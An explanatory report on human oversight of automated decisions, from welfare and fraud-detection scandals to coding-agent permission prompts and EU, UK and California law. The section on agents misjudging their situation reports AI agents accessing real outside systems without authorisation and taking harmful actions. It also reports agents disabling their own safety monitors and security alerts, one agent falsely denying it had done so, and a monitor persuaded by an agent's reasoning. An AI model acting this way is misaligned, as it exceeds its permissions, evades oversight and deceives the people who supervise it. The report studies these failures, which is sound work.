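*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did notice when a risk score was wrong. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records about the family. If the estimated risk that a child would later be taken from home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval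 to close such a case.

The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs into some of the scores. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls before and after the tool was introduced.

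Staff had not simply ignored the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label by the corrected calculation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But they treated right and wrong scores differently:

| Score on the screen | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| Any case labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| 11 to 15, but should have been higher | almost 60% |
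| Other cases with 11 to 15 | around 30% |

Two cases with the same displayed score thus had very different chances of being investigated, depending on whether that score was lower than it should have been. Staff investigated cases that should have been labelled mandatory at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

Social workers' visits gave further evidence that staff had chosen well. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score should have been higher went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

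Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory, and below the highest scores they treated inflated and correct scores almost the same. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because the corrected score is only another prediction and the call itself may have raised concerns.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did so well, but they suggest several reasons. Staff heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's database, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score might not check the records as carefully. It may also have helped that the screen did not explain the score, because a neat summary of the inputs could have discouraged staff from opening the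 original records.

### Recruiters who search for themselves

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) also compared recruiters' own searches with an algorithm's suggestions. The study covered 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggested candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the suggestions before searching the database, or skip them and just search. The system hid candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender.

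The researchers measured whether qualified women and men had equal chances of selection:

gender ratio = share of qualified women selected ÷ share of qualified men selected

If a recruiter contacts 9 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 200 qualified men, the ratio is 9% ÷ 10% = 0.9. A ratio of 1 means equal chances.

Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the software did, and the lists became fairer as recruiters gave candidates more thought. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. People and the software together were therefore fairer than either alone, whereas in most of the experiments that measured accuracy, the combination did not outperform both.

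Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed, so differences between vacancies could account for some of the result. Jobindex also has no data on whom employers hired. A recruiter could contact equal shares of women and men and still overlook the best candidates, so the study gives evidence about gender balance but not about wrong hiring decisions.

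### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. MiDAS made many of the fraud findings with no human involvement. It also started other cases that it then referred to an investigator.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

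| How the agency reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% error rate often given in news reports covers only roughly the first 20,000 computer-only cases that the agency reviewed (Associated Press, 2017).

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed, but this does not prove that investigators halved the error rate. The agency did not assign cases at random, so those it referred to investigators may already have differed from the others. The comparison could also underestimate the investigators' contribution, because it includes only cases that ended in a penalty and omits those in which an investigator cleared someone.

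Investigators still left thousands of wrong fraud findings in place, often because they used the same flawed method as the computer, which spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives this method as the reason for 72% of 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement.

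Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaged over the quarter, that is $500 a week. The claimant truthfully reported no wages for those eight weeks, but appears to have hidden $4,000. An investigator who looks only at the quarterly total will confirm the computer's result. Weekly pay records would show the mistake, but the agency said that employers were often reluctant to provide them.

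A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Intent is difficult to establish from wage records alone, but an investigator could ask about it.

Appeals caught few of the errors. People had resolved 4,955 fraud findings through appeals, about 7% of the combined total of appealed and reviewed cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left these decisions to trained staff. It later settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the practices it had adopted since then, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

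Compensation took much longer. In a separate lawsuit, claimants said the state had seized their wages and tax refunds without due process. Michigan's Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The state announced a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a court approved it in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began making fraud findings. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

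### Who could have stopped Robodebt?

Australia used a similar calculation on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme later known as Robodebt compared the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the system could spread the annual figure evenly across fortnights and calculate a debt. The result could be badly wrong for someone with irregular work.

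Government staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply, the government could rely on the averaged figure. The number of letters it sent about mismatches rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week by late 2016.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to summon witnesses and documents, reported that many people had been in a position to stop the scheme. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that basing debts on averaged income would not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and indicated that no new legislation was necessary. Ministers who relied on that document could have rejected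 the scheme, but they were unaware of the legal problem.

Staff who handled the cases could see that debts were wrong. One of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in 2017, but she had no power to change the calculation and the scheme continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme the same year. The Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, whose report did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

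Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had independent information and the authority to cancel a debt. From 2017, some of them ruled that averaged income alone could not prove that someone owed money. The department did not challenge these rulings at a higher level, where a decision would have been published and could have influenced other cases. It accepted each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft.

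The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the debts were unlawful and a recipient took a case to the Federal Court. When that court approved a settlement for recipients in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

### What reviewers needed

The hotline staff did better than Michigan's investigators largely because they had independent information. They could compare a faulty score with a phone call and a correct database, while an investigator with only a quarterly wage total had nothing to check the computer's output against. Such information helps only if it is relevant, as shown by the judges who put too much weight on out-of-state addresses.

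Gathering the evidence needed to check a decision also takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline staff had time to inspect the records behind a score. Robodebt was meant to save money partly by cutting the hours that staff had spent obtaining pay records, which left nobody checking individual cases.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. Hotline staff could close cases labelled mandatory if they asked a supervisor, and they closed about a third of them. Colleen Taylor had no such authority over the Robodebt calculation. But authority alone does not ensure better decisions. Commissioners in Dane County could override every recommendation, and their accuracy did not change.

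No agency has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The effect of feedback is the hardest to judge, because in these cases it often reached people who did not act on it. The hotline's managers learned from social workers' visits which families had needed help. Courts learn how released defendants behave, but not how jailed ones would have behaved. In Michigan and Australia, successful appeals showed that the calculations were producing false debts, but the agencies corrected only the cases appealed and kept using the same method for everyone else.

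## Can people supervise chat assistants and software agents in daily use?

A hotline worker in Allegheny County judged one family at a time and could open its records. Someone who uses a chat assistant usually reviews the answer alone, and often asked the question because they did not know the answer. The assistant gives millions of such answers that no second person sees. A software agent is a language model with tools for running commands, editing files or sending messages. It is harder to supervise because it may take hundreds of actions on one task, more than its user has time to read.

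### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts keep finding AI inventions in legal filings, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Lawyers should be good at catching these errors, since they are professionally bound to check what they file and can look up cases in a legal database. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer and researcher in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions about such filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 entries in late December 2025, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 1,545 on 4 June 2026. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. It has therefore grown by about five cases a day throughout 2026.

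Charlotin's list cannot show how often lawyers fail to check. It does not count all the filings that people prepared with AI, so the 2,184 cases might be one in a thousand of those filings or one in a million. A case enters the list only if someone notices the fabrication and a court writes about it. In a description reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says that he does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. The list also includes people who represent themselves and have no professional duty to check. The growth in cases could come from more careless filing, more use of AI or more alert judges.

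The individual entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* give more detail about what went wrong. In a Utah case from 2025, an unlicensed law clerk used a citation that ChatGPT had invented, and neither lawyer reviewed the petition before filing it. In an earlier case against the airline Avianca, lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin records that they stood by the decisions when the court and the other side questioned them, and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. Unlike the physicians in the diagnosis experiments, who had to judge plausible advice on its merits, these lawyers only needed to check a source other than the chatbot.

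Specialist research tools make this check easier but do not replace it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Chatbots that change their answers

There is no single database to consult for most everyday questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, use of current information, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

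Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that the chatbots it tested answered many questions reliably, and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers at different times. The test used only 22 questions, too few to estimate an error rate for chatbots in general.

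Someone who asks a chatbot a question only once can't tell that it would answer differently tomorrow. Asking several times can expose inconsistent answers, but not an outdated rule that the chatbot repeats each time. So a user who needs to know about a benefit should check the date and region on an official page.

Many users may not realise how often they need to check AI answers. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine people who used AI to find facts every day said they had never encountered a hallucination. Some may ask only easy questions, but models still guess often enough that others have probably accepted a falsehood without noticing.

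An organisation can appoint people to review conversations, although it is hard to keep the work meaningful. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chat assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and they liked sharing examples with each other. They still doubted that their feedback had any effect, and a better interface could not resolve this, because the lecturer used the feedback to update the assistant only once. The study did not measure how many errors the tutors caught.

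### Approving, interrupting and being asked

A chat assistant's wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can delete a file before its user has read anything. Developers therefore added permission prompts, which pause the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. Users who turn the prompts off move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they no longer approve actions beforehand but can still watch and interrupt. The agent can also stop on its own to ask a clarifying question, such as whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers copies of the code that colleagues share.

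Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people use these controls in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

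Part of the rise in interruptions may simply replace refusals, without adding any supervision. A user who sees every action in advance can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but a user who has turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. The data also do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or staff may have watched it less closely.

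On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it asks partly because it is uncertain. Anthropic did not measure how many of the questions were useful, in the sense that the answer would change what the agent does. It acknowledges that Claude may ask needlessly or fail to stop when it should.

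Even so, users are often absent during the most complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are estimates because Claude made the classifications from limited information about each agent.

### Does approving wear people out?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. A user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. Doing that properly requires following the agent's plans, reasoning and choice of tools, which arrive faster than anyone can read. After many approval requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the researchers call approval fatigue. They also lose skill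 over time, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

The researchers add that training could make this worse. If a developer counts each approval as a success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. The researchers argue from earlier research and report no new measurements, but Anthropic has since published figures that test parts of their argument.

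Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This approval rate fits the theory, but it would also be appropriate if 97% of the actions were harmless. To distinguish between the two explanations, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. An automated reviewer judged the same commands. The table is based on Anthropic's counts.

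| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Early in a session, testers refused about 17%, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although hasty testers may also have got through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

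Fatigue cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. They may never have been reading closely. They worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes would not damage their own projects, so real developers might take more care. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

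Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they have not become passive about everything. A plan covers the whole approach, so a user can compare it with what they wanted, while a request to run one command often makes sense only to someone who has followed the previous fifty. The rejection rate for plans counts against the broadest form of the argument by Mitchell and colleagues, though a user may reject a plan because it is inconvenient, without noticing any danger in it.

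Their claim about lost skill remains untested here. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, ample time for skills to fade. But figures on approvals and interruptions do not measure how well those users could do the work or spot a fault on their own.

### When the agent misjudges its situation

Clarifying questions help only if the agent recognises that it has something to ask. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. They tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and took harmful actions to complete the task.

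Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that the models believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers made it clearer to one model that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of that model with no task to finish, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely than the agent in the middle of the task to recognise a real system.

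ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports a second failure, in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor from a program it was moving, then falsely told its user that it had not. In another incident, an agent turned off security alerts because of an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Asking the user could have settled the matter. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

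These are only a few incidents, and Anthropic thinks its own are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. But they show that a user cannot take an agent's silence, or its later assurance, as proof that nothing went wrong. Confessions might help with the false denial, but less with the misjudgement.

### Which safeguards have researchers measured?

The simplest proposal is to show people fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks rarely, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions, with ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them. At the rates from Anthropic's experiment, a user who has to approve all 300 catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 and 5% after that, and so stops 0.7 of the ten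 on average. If a filter shows the user only 20 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the user catches 17% of those eight and stops 1.4 on average. The filter roughly doubles the number stopped, even though two dangerous actions go through unseen, but more than eight of the ten still get through.

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), fewer prompts did not improve protection. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private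 information.

The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

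By these counts, the group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, which puts the group that approved every action at roughly 60%. The second figure is far better than the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers. The two experiments differed in their people, their tasks and how often something was wrong. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. Daily use of real agents is closer to Anthropic's test, so Yan's figure for individual approvals may be too optimistic.

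A related proposal is a short list of actions that always need a person's approval. A list of only irreversible actions could be very short. Anthropic's usage study estimated that 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would produce four prompts. The closest test of such a list is Yan's "ask" rules, under which people approved most of the overreach they were asked about. A list ensures that someone sees the request, but that person still needs enough information to know when to refuse it.

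Some platforms let users do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service with two levels of review. In simple cases the user confirms the action, and in others the agent hands over control so that the user can change details or add information. The paper also lists plan review and warnings about irreversible actions as features that platforms have adopted, but adoption does not show that they prevent errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end, but this preference does not show that they caught more mistakes.

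Review by a second system has been measured most often. Claude Code's auto mode sends most commands to a separate model, which blocks those it considers dangerous or outside what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, adding the testers' refusals to the reviewer's would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

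The reviewer did less well on mistakes that agents had made in real work. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 such mistakes. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

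Data from real sessions also favour the automated reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because another model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Automated review may not always be better, since people in Yan's experiment who approved each of 18 actions blocked at least as much overreach as the automated reviewer did.

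A second system is also less useful if the agent can persuade it. When Anthropic replayed the security incidents, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning missed the worst one because it accepted the agent's argument that the environment was simulated. The reviewer in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not its explanations, and it would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

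The remaining proposal is to make errors easier to undo. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, because software that stores earlier versions allows the user to inspect and reverse the edits. In interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno and colleagues found that the scope and risk of an action influenced whether people allowed it. They recommend that permission requests show more clearly whether an action can be undone. None of these studies tested whether making actions reversible reduces the harm agents do. Restoring an earlier version of a file helps only if someone notices the fault in time, and it cannot take back a secret the agent has already published.

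## What does the law require of human oversight?

People who use a chat assistant or a coding agent can mostly decide how closely to check it. Legislators have concentrated on systems that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, which the European Union's AI Act calls high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants.

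Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A company cannot avoid this requirement by leaving the final decision to a person. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The first three paragraphs of Article 14 give providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, a general duty to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also suit the system's dangers, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

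The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table summarises the list on the European Commission's *Article 14* page and adds made-up examples for software that looks for bleeding in head scans.

| Clause | Overseers must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | A radiologist knows that nobody tested the tool on children |
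| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may look less carefully at a scan without an alert |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" is a probability or a place in the queue |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She diagnoses a bleed that the tool missed |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She switches the tool off, and new scans join the ordinary queue |

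Clause 4(b) requires the provider only to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to protect them from it, since ChatGPT's errors misled even doctors with AI training. Similarly, clause 4(d) gives overseers the power to override but does not ensure that they use it on the right cases.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of missing people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. They can work for different organisations, and one can be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

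The rule works only if the two people judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the figure stays at 10%. Two strangers who look very alike could fool both reviewers, so the real benefit probably falls between these two cases.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained. Police must still follow a weaker rule in Article 26, which bars them from basing a decision with adverse legal effects only on a match from recorded footage.

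### What the vendor must do and what the hospital must do

The Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The provider chooses the oversight measures before selling the system. It either builds them in, as with a stop button, or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. It must also describe them in the instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Deployers that use systems for purposes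 listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, must also tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Both sides could meet the most visible of these duties and still leave the overseer unable to do the job. For example, a vendor might supply a working override button, and the hospital might assign a qualified radiologist but give her only 20 seconds per scan. Article 26 requires "necessary support" but sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether 20 seconds was enough.

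### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, less than a month before the first were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as CV sorting and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
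| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in use by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A European welfare agency could therefore start using a risk score in 2027 and have until 2030 to meet the requirements for overseeing it.

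The same law relaxed a more general duty on organisations that provide or use any AI system. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it. The separate requirement to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training still applies.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked for standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

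The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it as the *AI trustworthiness framework* in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list has sections on testing for automation bias, on overload, on keeping biometric reviewers independent, and on cases where nobody could intervene in time. These sections address several weaknesses in the wording of Article 14, but the final version may differ.

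Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, and will not be binding. The July law calls for further guidelines on the oversight requirements and on deployers' duties. In the meantime, organisations can consult a non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

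### When a score becomes the decision

The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, since its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, does not exclude such software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Mondaq, a legal news site, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

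The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add a person to the process, because a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the rule. A bank could hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign every refusal. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system stays high-risk whoever makes the final decision.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency disclosed only the general method. It argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

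The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360 quotes the court as observing that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the lender's step had counted, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency as well as the lender must therefore comply with Article 22.

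As the National Law Review explains, the ruling left a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The ruling did not ban credit scores, but its reasoning could apply well beyond lending. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) called the ruling "of ground-breaking importance for AI-based decisions". For example, a firm that ranks job applicants could be making the decision if employers almost never interview low-ranked applicants.

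"Draws strongly" has no numerical definition, and a high rate of agreement with an algorithm is weak evidence of reliance on it, as the bail trial in Dane County showed. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores might have refused most of them anyway because of their debts. To establish how much the score matters, a court would need to know how the bank treats applicants with similar finances but different scores.

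### Rules in Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

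An employee who signs every refusal without reading it would probably fail the British test, which concerns what the person does. An employee who reads each file carefully and then follows the score almost every time might pass. A European court could still find that the bank draws strongly on the score, because the SCHUFA ruling concerns how much the outcome depends on the machine.

The 2025 Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions. EU law forbids significant automated decisions outside the three exceptions, but UK law now allows most of them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

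California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower. It covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can do so, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and doctor's recommendation. Insurers must also review the software's performance periodically.

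Unlike the British test, the law specifies the expertise and the evidence that a reviewer needs. It sets no minimum time for the review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor cannot consider someone's medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short would appear to break SB 1120, but a regulator would need the insurer's records to find out how long a review took.

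### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who co-wrote the 2019 laboratory study of risk scores, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green concludes that all of them rely on people for oversight that, according to the research, people cannot reliably provide.

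His second objection is that the rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency criticised for its risk score can reply that a trained official makes every decision. If the official cannot recognise a bad score, this reply protects the agency and the vendor but not the public, and the official may take the blame when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

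Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. To test its oversight, a benefits agency could mix 50 debts known to be false into 1,000 test cases. If staff caught only five of the 50, the agency could not cite their review to justify the system.

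Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively but, unlike Green's proposal, does not require a trial with the actual overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address such a requirement. An inspector can check that a stop button works but would need an experiment to find out whether a tired reviewer will press it in time. The section on automation bias in DIN's draft standard could bring the European rules closer to Green's proposal.

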